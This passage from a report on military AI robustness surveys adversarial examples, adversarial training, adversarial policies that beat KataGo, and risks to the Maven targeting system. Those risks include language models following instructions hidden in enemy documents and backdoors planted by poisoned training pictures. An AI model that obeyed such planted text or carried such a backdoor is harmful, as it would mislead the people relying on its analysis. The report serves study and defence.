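Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that testers can look for. If random changes fool a classifier when a gradient attack can't, the gradient attack is probably malfunctioning. An attack is also suspect if the classifier still gets some pictures right when the attacker may change them without limit, because an attacker who can replace the entire picture should always win. A military buyer could ask a supplier for both checks at little expense.

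Both defences without obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate its designers' claims.

### Thirteen more in 2020

Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. Hardly any designers of new defences had tried adaptive attacks on them in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then attacked thirteen recent defences from the main conferences to see whether better testing had produced better defences. They got past all thirteen and reduced most of the defended classifiers to the accuracy of an undefended model.

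Most of the designers had attacked their own work in good faith, but often with an attack that someone else had built for an older defence. Many had also given the attack a poor goal. An attack works by maximising some measure of the classifier's error, and in several cases a higher value of that measure did not mean that the classifier was closer to a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own, and often targeted the one or two components that a complicated defence depended on.

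Some designers combined their idea with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was stronger than either part. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone. They conclude that nobody had tested the underlying ideas hard enough to know whether they have value. In all but one case, the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked.

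Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random. But they reported every defence they had chosen, and these had passed peer review at selective conferences. A supplier's own figure for robust accuracy is therefore best read as an upper limit, even if the supplier is honest and competent. Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. A military that wants a realistic figure has to pay skilled people to attack each system, and pay them again when the system changes. Researchers who tried to defend Go-playing programs against a known trick had a similar problem.

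The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had started a programme on this problem in 2019, called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). It aimed to develop a theory of what makes machine learning vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and a way to test those defences under realistic conditions. Its best-known public products are for testing and include Armory (a platform for running attacks against defences on a large scale), a software library of attacks and defences, and a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. These are useful because bad tests had caused much of the trouble, but none of them is a robust classifier that a programme office could buy. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds no defence that combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to work with large models.

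### How adversarial training works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned an older idea into the method that survived. Ordinary training shows a network a picture *x* with its correct label *y* and adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce a measure of error, the loss *L*. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each picture:

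choose *θ* to minimise E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *δ* is the change the attacker makes, ‖*δ*‖ is its size, and E is the average over the training data. The formula describes a contest between an attacker, who picks *δ* to make the loss as large as possible, and a designer, who picks *θ* to make that worst loss as small as possible. In practice, training repeats these steps:

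1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Attack each one with PGD, using the network as it is at that moment.
3. Adjust the network's parameters so that it labels the attacked pictures correctly.
4. Take the next batch and attack it afresh, because the network has changed.

Robustness depends on the strength of the attack in step 2 and on the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against a quick attack with a single large step, it learned to recognise that attack's typical changes and had no robustness against PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every picture to the same category, though they learned the task well with ordinary training.

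On CIFAR-10, a large network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, its accuracy depended on what the attacker knew.

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87.3% |
| Pictures designed against a similar network with ordinary training | 85.6% |
| Pictures designed against a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| Pictures designed against the network itself | 45.8% |

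An attacker who prepared on an ordinary network achieved almost nothing against the robust model, but in RAND's experiment secrecy did little to protect an undefended classifier. Secrecy therefore seems to protect a robust model much better than an ordinary one, although the two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison. If so, a force loses more when the enemy captures a robust model than when it captures an ordinary one.

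Training takes longer as well. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps for each CIFAR-10 picture, and each takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step on that picture. With the ordinary step included, the total is roughly eight times as much. They also made the network's layers ten times as wide, which can multiply the computing by about a hundred. Together, these two changes explain how estimates of the computing needed can reach several hundred times that of ordinary training.

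The protection covers only the changes that the designer put into the formula. On a simpler task, recognising handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker exceeded that limit. Athalye and colleagues note that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection against changes that are small by a different measure, such as large changes to a few pixels. Tyres on a wing are a large change to a small part of a picture. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained by the standard recipe to cope with them, so a military would also have to train it on disguises and guess which ones to include.

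### Why accuracy on ordinary pictures falls

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that training a network on difficult pictures can make it worse at classifying easy ones. Their proof uses an artificial task simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose that a classifier has to tell tanks from lorries using two kinds of evidence. One is a strong feature, such as a gun barrel, that is right with probability *p* = 0.95 and is too large for the attacker to change. The other is 10,000 faint features, perhaps tiny differences in texture, each right about 51% of the time. The errors of the faint features are independent, so their average is right more than 99% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on them and nearly ignore the gun barrel.

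Random noise makes each faint feature vary by about 1 unit, while tanks and lorries differ by only 0.06 on average. An attacker who shifts every faint feature by 0.06 can make a tank's texture look exactly like a lorry's, which cuts the classifier's accuracy from 99% to less than 1%.

The designer must decide how often the classifier should follow the gun barrel when it and the texture disagree. Without an attacker, they disagree in about 5% of cases, and the texture is almost always right. An attacker raises that to about 95%, and in those cases the gun barrel is right. The classifier cannot detect whether there is an attack. Compared with always following the texture, following the gun barrel in a fifth of all disagreements lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point when there is no attack and raises it by about 19 points when there is one.

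| Share of disagreements in which the classifier trusts the strong feature | Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 0% |
| One fifth | 99% | 19% |
| Four fifths | 96% | 76% |
| All | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues show that a classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − *d* has a robust accuracy of at most *d* · *p*/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.95, each point of clean accuracy that the designer gives up raises this limit by 19 points. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is part of the task itself.

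In their experiments on real pictures, however, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had only a few training pictures, most clearly for handwritten digits. It worked like extra training data, since it taught the network which small differences to ignore. The benefit disappeared as they added pictures, and with the full collection the robust networks were less accurate than the ordinary ones. Armed forces often have few labelled pictures of enemy equipment, so adversarial training may improve both robustness and accuracy in some military classifiers. But the effect was weaker for photographs than for digits, and nobody seems to have measured it on military data.

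Ordinary networks showed a related pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and found that more accurate classifiers could generally be fooled by smaller changes. According to a formula fitted to these results, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts the necessary change by about two thirds. The study suggests that a network must be sensitive to small details to distinguish similar breeds of dog, and that an attacker can exploit this sensitivity. This was a tendency among networks of that time, and there are exceptions. The vision transformer that Kumar and Agarwal tested against patches was more accurate than an older network both with and without an attack.

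### What more data and computing power have bought

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of automated attacks on every classifier submitted to it. In a copy of its CIFAR-10 table from about 2024, on the *Initial Query* page of Carlini's website, the top model has 93.3% clean accuracy (without an attack) and 71.1% robust accuracy (under attack). These figures are 6 and about 25 points higher than those of the network of Mądry and colleagues. The model's designers added 50 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images. On ImageNet, the best models at around the same time had roughly 79% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy, but the attacks made changes to the images that were only half as large.

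Better results have come slowly and have taken a great deal of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) estimated how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network size and the amount of data. Their best model reached 74%. They predicted that accuracy would rise slowly from there and level off at about 90%, and they judged it impractical to go far beyond 74% by scale alone. In a small test, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, because some of the changes made a picture look like something else. The last ten points may therefore not be a fault in the software, but the best model still scored about 16 points below people on these tiny pictures.

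These scores are still upper limits in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, since the leaderboard relies on automated attacks. The risk that they are too high is smaller than it was for the broken defences, because nearly all the leading models use adversarial training, which doesn't depend on hiding the gradient.

In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial training to the military task of recognising vehicles and ships in overhead radar images. They trained three networks on MSTAR, a public dataset with ten types of ground vehicle, and on five types of ship from a second dataset. They then attacked the networks using 20 steps of PGD with the usual limit of 8.

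| Network | Vehicles, no attack | Vehicles, attacked | Ships, no attack | Ships, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% | 54.5% | 42.4% |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% | 52.1% | 41.8% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% | 45.0% | 39.0% |

For vehicles, the choice between Attn-CNN and Two-Stream is a real case of the choice between systems A and B in the earlier example. Two-Stream is about 3 points worse in ordinary use and 8 points better under attack, so it is the better choice if the enemy attacks more than about 26% of the images. AlexNet is worse than Two-Stream on every measure, and for ships Attn-CNN is slightly better than Two-Stream both with and without an attack. A buyer faces a tradeoff between two designs only when neither is better on every measure.

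Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, but running the finished network doesn't have to. Wickramasinghe and colleagues mainly wanted to fit robust networks onto small, low-power chips, such as those on satellites. They made AlexNet 18 times smaller by removing its less useful parts and storing its numbers less precisely, and its robust accuracy on vehicles fell by only 2.3 points.

The figures are less informative about what an enemy could do, because the attacks changed the pixels of a finished image, which an enemy on the ground can't do directly. Someone with reflectors or a transmitter has less control over individual pixels but can make much larger changes than the limit of 8 allows. The results also don't show how much adversarial training reduced clean accuracy, because all three networks had it. On the ship images, with only 500 for training, the best network was wrong almost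 half the time even without an attack.

### Whether the price is unavoidable

Yang and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that classifiers of real pictures can be both accurate and robust. In common image datasets, two pictures from different categories are nearly always much more than 2*ε* apart, where *ε* is the largest change the attacker may make. A classifier that gives each picture the label of the nearest category could in principle be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. If the closest picture of a lorry is more than 2*ε* away from a picture of a tank, the attacker can move the tank by *ε* and it will still be closer to where it started than to any lorry. On this view, robust networks lose accuracy because of the way researchers train them, and the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues is a poor model of real pictures because its two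 categories overlap once an attacker interferes.

The argument shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to find it. A classifier based on the exact location of every category is easy to define but very hard to learn from a limited number of examples. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated the argument in 2018. They accepted that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given collection of pictures, but argued that current networks may still get part of their accuracy from fragile features, which robust training stops them from using.

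The history of the CIFAR-10 results gives Yang and colleagues some support. If the tradeoff were fixed, robust accuracy could not have risen from 46% to 71% while clean accuracy also rose. But ordinary networks now reach about 99% clean accuracy, almost 6 points more than the most robust model on the 2024 table. A military that buys a robust classifier today accepts this loss of accuracy, whether or not better methods could one day remove it.

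### Cyber defence, where every target is an opponent

The tradeoff is awkward for software that detects cyber attacks. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) describes a system trained to spot messages between malicious software and the people controlling it. Attackers can alter the messages to evade the system. The defender can train the system on altered messages, but this may make it worse at spotting unaltered ones. A tank classifier's clean accuracy measures its performance when the enemy isn't interfering, but in this case the unaltered messages also come from attackers. The defender therefore has to choose between catching many careless attackers and catching a few careful ones.

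Hoffman thinks cyber defence is harder for machine learning than autonomous weapons are. Combat is episodic and equipment changes slowly, while hackers can probe a network all the time and learn from each other's successes. They also supply much of the data the defender learns from, so they can gradually accustom a system to their presence. Because malware changes constantly, the defender has to keep retraining, which may undo earlier work on robustness. Drone warfare in Ukraine has since become less episodic than Hoffman assumed, so some of these difficulties now apply to weapons too.

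His evidence consists mostly of examples, and he acknowledges that only a tiny fraction of robustness research deals with cyber defence. In one example, researchers took apart an antivirus program that was in use and found that it strongly associated certain strings of characters with harmless files. When they attached those strings to malicious files, the program let the files through.

Designers can defend against this trick by building a classifier that counts only signs of malice and ignores signs of innocence, so adding harmless material to a file can't help the attacker. This classifier is less accurate overall, but its owner knows which trick it resists and can cover its weaknesses with other tools. Microsoft's antivirus service used three such classifiers alongside other methods. Malicious software also has to keep working after its author disguises it, and a defender can run a suspicious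 file in isolation to see what it does. Hoffman reports that companies that combine tools this way generally do not regard attacks on the machine-learning part as a serious threat.

### Managing the risk without a robust model

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) go further and advise most companies not to build robust models. They assume that attacks always succeed against an ordinary model and always fail against a robust one, and that all errors are equally harmful. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. The robust model is then worth having only if *Ap* is greater than *z*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Training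 costs weaken the case for a robust model further.

No existing robust model stops every attack, so their formula flatters robustness. A more realistic version uses the robust accuracy *r* and lets an error under attack cost *k* times as much as an ordinary error. If attacks always fool the ordinary model, the two models are equally good when *p*/(1 − *p*) = *z*/(*kr*). The figures of Mądry and colleagues, with *z* = 7.9 points and *r* = 45.8%, give these thresholds:

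| Cost of an error under attack | Share of inputs that must be attacks before robustness pays |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times an ordinary error | 1.7% |
| The same as an ordinary error | 15% |
| One tenth of an ordinary error | 63% |

The claim that robustness is a form of combat power therefore holds only where attacks are frequent or damaging enough. An air-defence system that an enemy can blind just before a raid belongs in the top row, because one successful attack could mean losing an airfield. The bottom row might describe a targeting system whose ordinary errors kill bystanders, while enemy attacks mostly hide a few lorries. There, a robust model that makes more ordinary errors could do more harm than the attacks it prevents.

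Raff and colleagues prefer to reduce *p* by changing the system around the model. A company can require users to register before they query the model, retrain it regularly so that old attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of its decisions. In one of their cases, criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. A more robust face recogniser might have helped, but in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have made the fraud much harder. In another case, apparently the antivirus attack that Hoffman describes, they accept that robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies, because the company sold its program to home users and anybody could take a copy apart.

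Several of these measures don't transfer to a battlefield. An enemy doesn't need an account to drive a decoy past a camera, and there is no time for a second check in a drone's last seconds before impact. A weapon is also more like the antivirus program than the tax office, because the enemy can collect copies of it. Regular retraining does transfer, and so does asking a person to check doubtful targets while the radio link holds. Raff and colleagues in any case make an exception for governments, whose opponents are states with the resources to try many kinds of attack at once. Once a government has closed the easier routes, attacking the model becomes the easiest one left.

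The value of a robust model depends on how often the enemy attacks, so a force could carry two models, using the more accurate one in quiet periods and the more robust one during attacks. The compressed versions of Attn-CNN and Two-Stream take up less than one megabyte each, so storage need not be an obstacle. Operators would need an independent way to tell when an attack has begun, such as regular checks of the software's output by people or another sensor.

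## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

Image classifiers make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so their weakness under attack might only mean that they aren't good enough yet. Researchers can test that idea with the board game Go, because the best Go programs have been far stronger than any human for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that plays like a beginner but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

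### Training an opponent for one program

KataGo learned Go by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to explore possible continuations. Each step of this search is called a "visit", and more visits make the program stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes better than any human at about 128 visits per move, and they gave it 4,096 in most of their tests.

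The researchers trained their own program, the adversary, in nearly the same way. The main difference was that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. When it explored continuations, it also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers needed to run the network on any position but didn't need to read its internal parameters. Because the adversary began with random moves, they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved, over about a million games.

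An early adversary beat KataGo with a trick that had little to do with playing Go. A game ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The trick worked only when KataGo explored few or no future moves. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost every game. But the rule created another weakness in positions where passing is the right move, and when the researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program, they found a much more serious problem.

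### The ring

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it, so a group with few empty points around it is in danger. The new adversary exploited this in three steps:

1. It places a few stones where KataGo will surround them. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
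2. It surrounds the ring from the outside, while holding enough of the rest of the board for a capture to decide the game.
3. It fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures the whole ring at once.

KataGo could save the ring by capturing the few stones inside it first. An amateur would find a correct defence virtually every time, according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A similarly overconfident weapon that switched to a cautious mode when its confidence fell would switch too late.

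KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested a cause in a comment on an online post, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He proposed that the network estimates how many empty points a group has by passing information from stone to stone, a shortcut that works in more than 99.9% of cases. In a ring, the information can travel round and return to where it started, so the network may count the same points twice and overestimate the ring's safety. Such rings are rare in normal play, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right.

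### Average strength and worst-case strength

A program's average strength is how well it does against the opponents it usually meets, and its worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent best suited to beating it. KataGo's worst-case strength was far below its average strength. It beats the world's best players but loses to an adversary that novices can beat. That adversary played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

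Greater skill helped against crude opponents. An older version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed its stones at random. The newest version did much better, and a few visits per move were enough to protect either version. More search helped little against the trained adversary, though. When Wang and colleagues raised KataGo's search from 4,096 visits per move to 10 million, about 2,400 times as many, the adversary's win rate fell only from 97% to 72%. With that much search, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. They also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from lost games, and it chose a losing move every time.

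The result is strong evidence that capability alone doesn't make a program robust, at least when the program learns by playing itself. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of AI, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### Using the trick by hand, and against other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's co-authors, studied the adversary's games and then used its method without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a custom version of KataGo that was the strongest program on the server at the time. Pelrine also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Pelrine said the trick is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Mezha.Media.

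The adversary did much worse against programs it had never played, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even those win rates are remarkable for a novice-level player, since the best humans almost never beat these programs. But Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the same trick, and people have also used it against ELF OpenGo and two other programs. The adversary kept predicting KataGo's moves whichever program it played, whereas a person who understood the trick could adapt it. Keeping a system's details secret may therefore stop an enemy from reusing a trick that worked elsewhere, but it is less useful once the enemy understands why the trick works.

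### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues then tried to make Go programs robust. They considered Go a favourable case, since the programs are already far better than people and an attacker can make only legal moves. Go is also a contest by nature, so it has no fundamental conflict between ordinary and robust performance like the one that Tsipras and colleagues described for classifiers. They tested three defences:

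- **Practice on ring positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring already on the board, and later raised this to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against the adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary.
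- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network combines information from neighbouring points, which Wu suspected was part of the problem. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

The researchers tested each defence with new adversaries trained to beat it. The table's last column compares the computing used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train the program it attacked.

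| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker wins | Attacker's computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Adapted ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
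| Nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Long, thin ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues had put the cost of the original attack at 14%. The 10% comes from a later, higher estimate of KataGo's own training.)

Every defence stopped the original adversary almost completely but failed against a new one, much like the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Most of the new attacks still used rings, with differences in shape that a person would hardly notice. The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot capture the one stone it needs in return, because the rules forbid repeating a position.

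The vision transformer's result counts against Wu's suspicion that the type of network caused the weakness. This program lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The 467% figure makes the attack look more demanding than it was, because the program had received little training and most of the attacker's computing went into the original adversary. Adapting that adversary took about 73% of the computing used to train the program. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two types of network, and Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable.

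The defences did make attacks take more computing to train. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by a single V100 data-centre chip), while the best attack on the nine-round program took 7,337 and won far less often. That program was also much harder to beat when it had more time to explore. The long, thin ring won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A planning tool with minutes to spare could benefit from combining robust training with extra computing, but a drone in its last seconds of flight probably couldn't.

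The nine-round program was more robust but weaker in ordinary play. When both had 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo beat it in 66% of games. Tseng and colleagues accepted this because they prioritised robustness, and they note that KataGo's developer was less willing to give up ordinary strength. His choice was reasonable, as most people use KataGo to practise or to analyse games and few of them meet an opponent trained to beat it. An army in peacetime has a similar incentive to favour ordinary performance over robustness.

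### What a wartime enemy would lack

The adversary played about a million games against an unchanging copy of KataGo. An army that encountered an enemy system 100 times a day would need almost 28 years for that many trials, and people could die in a failed trial. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before their adversary found it. So an enemy who can only watch a system in action might miss a serious flaw for years.

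An enemy with a working copy of the model could test attacks in private. A captured drone might be enough, even if encryption protects the model inside, because the attack on KataGo required only running the network and seeing its output. A leaked model would also work. If the manufacturer had adapted an openly released model, the enemy could download the original and start testing before the war, though the resulting attack might not carry over fully to the adapted version.

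Finding a weakness may also become easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a program does badly. It doesn't require training an adversary and isn't tied to one type of program.

A copy is still less useful in war than in Go. A simulated Go board is identical to the real game, so a trick that works in training also works in a match. A simulated battlefield leaves out weather, distance, dirt and much else. In the RAND field test, patches worked almost perfectly when added digitally but far less well when printed and put on a Jeep. An enemy with a captured drone would also have to test its ideas outdoors, which is slower and easier to observe.

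The defender's other advantage is that it can update its system. Wang and colleagues found that different versions of KataGo had different weaknesses, and an adversary trained against an early version did badly against later ones. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports something similar for other AI agents, after testing six defences against 432 attackers each, with different training settings. The settings that produced the strongest attackers mostly differed from one defence to another. An enemy that develops its attack on an outdated copy may therefore have to repeat much of that work.

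If the enemy also gets the new version, adapting an old attack may take little computing. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the latest attacks to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues beat the May 2024 version by retraining an existing adversary for about 293 GPU-days, or about three days on 100 chips. That was less than 1% of the computing that had gone into KataGo by then.

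How long an attack keeps working therefore depends on how often the force updates its systems and how quickly the enemy captures each new version. Suppose an enemy needs 20 days to recover a copy and three more to adapt its attack. If the force updates every 30 days, the attack works for the last seven days of each cycle, or 23% of the time. If it updates every 21 days, the attack is never ready in time. This assumes that each update defeats the previous attack, which is optimistic. KataGo's updates stopped the original adversary because its developer knew about the ring and trained the program on it, but a military may not know which trick the enemy has found.

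An enemy needs a copy of an AI system mainly to discover a weakness, and may not need one to exploit it. Pelrine learned the ring trick from game records. If a laboratory with one captured drone found an equally simple trick, it could teach it to every unit at the front.

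## Poisoned data and planted instructions in military planning software

The adversary that beat KataGo had practised on a copy of it, but an enemy may not need a copy of planning software to mislead it. Such software takes in satellite pictures, drone video, captured documents and intercepted messages, and much of that material comes from the enemy.

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 war on Iran. Its image detectors can fail in the ways already described. It also contains language models, which may follow an instruction hidden in a document instead of just summarising it.

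### How Maven works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, usually just called Maven, is the platform that the data company Palantir built for the project. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes roughly this sequence:

1. Maven collects data from drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
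2. Detectors find possible targets in the pictures and mark each with a yellow box.
3. A person checks the labels and selects a target.
4. Maven ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel.
5. The user orders the strike and watches the result.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has managed production of the detectors. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, Maven also integrates technology from Amazon, Microsoft, L3Harris and other companies.

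Language models were added to Maven later, through a Palantir product that lets users question the system in ordinary English. One of the product's tools works on documents that users upload, and another provides assistants that can use other software. An unnamed NGA official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from the detectors. In an earlier exercise, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. These figures measure speed and staffing, and nobody seems to have fed Maven false data during the exercise.

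### What officials and reporters have said about the Iran war

Pentagon officials have confirmed that Maven had a large role. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven combines its sources into one picture, identifies the unit best placed to strike and generates courses of action (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). In June, he swore in a court declaration that Maven had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven performed, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

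News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post story in which two unnamed sources said that Maven, with Anthropic's model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that the system also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

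Officials and reporters also disagree about which language model did the work. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports that Stanley credited Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. He was giving evidence in a lawsuit that threatened the power supply of xAI's data centre, so he had a reason to emphasise Grok. Grok and Anthropic's Claude may both have been in use. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in September an under secretary of defense, Emil Michael, said that all Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago". But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that people familiar with the matter told the BBC that autumn that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the military had still been using it the week before. The Pentagon then said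 that it had stopped using Claude.

An outsider therefore can't take one model's published test results and treat them as a measure of Maven's robustness.

### Where an enemy could act

Text may be the easiest way for an enemy to attack military planning software. It can put false or harmful text on public websites, in radio messages it expects the US to intercept, or on a laptop it leaves behind. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites officials who say that Maven processes about six million pages a day. Reading them all would take 25,000 analysts, each reading a page every two minutes for eight hours.

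Older tricks, such as tyres, decoys and false radar echoes, can fool sensors. Maven also gives the enemy a reason to fake damage. Klare writes that after a strike the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. If an undamaged launcher looks destroyed, the system might leave it off the list.

An enemy could also corrupt a model through its training data, though more slowly. In May 2025, NGA's director said that the agency was starting to train the best commercial models on its own past reporting, according to MeriTalk (2025). Those reports are secret, so an enemy would struggle to alter them. But if an enemy deceived the analysts who wrote a report, the archive already contains their error.

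An error can also spread from one program to another. CSIS describes a Palantir demonstration in which Maven took in detections from an outside AI system and passed them to software agents, which answered questions about them. In another demonstration, an agent used detections from drones to recommend next steps. If a detector identifies an object as a launcher with only 60% confidence but passes on just the word "launcher", the next program has no basis for treating the detection with caution.

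Maven's many sources also protect it, much as a second kind of sensor protects a weapon. A planted message that a depot is empty is less convincing if a satellite shows lorries arriving there every night.

### Poisoned pictures

Data poisoning can leave a hidden flaw in a model, called a backdoor. To create one, the attacker plants training examples that pair a trigger, such as a symbol or a rare word, with a wrong output. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so they don't reveal the flaw.

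An enemy could also poison training data without breaking into a computer. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, three writers from the Army Cyber Institute imagine an enemy that paints red stars on armoured vehicles it expects the US to photograph in peacetime. A detector trained on the photographs might learn to identify enemy vehicles by their red stars. In wartime, the enemy would remove the stars and could paint them on civilian vehicles. The writers compare this with the fictitious army that the Allies used in 1944 to mislead Germany about the invasion of France. The trick would probably fail if the training set also had enough pictures of vehicles without stars. But checking the labels wouldn't expose it, because every label would be correct.

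Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, tested a more direct attack at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They collected 1,456 public pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small coloured patch to some of the training pictures and changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck", so that the detector would learn to detect a truck wherever the patch appeared. The table gives their best result at each level of poisoning for YOLOv10, a widely used detector. The F1 score measures ordinary performance and falls when a detector misses or mislabels objects.

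| Share of training pictures poisoned | Attack success | F1 score on clean pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 94.9% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |

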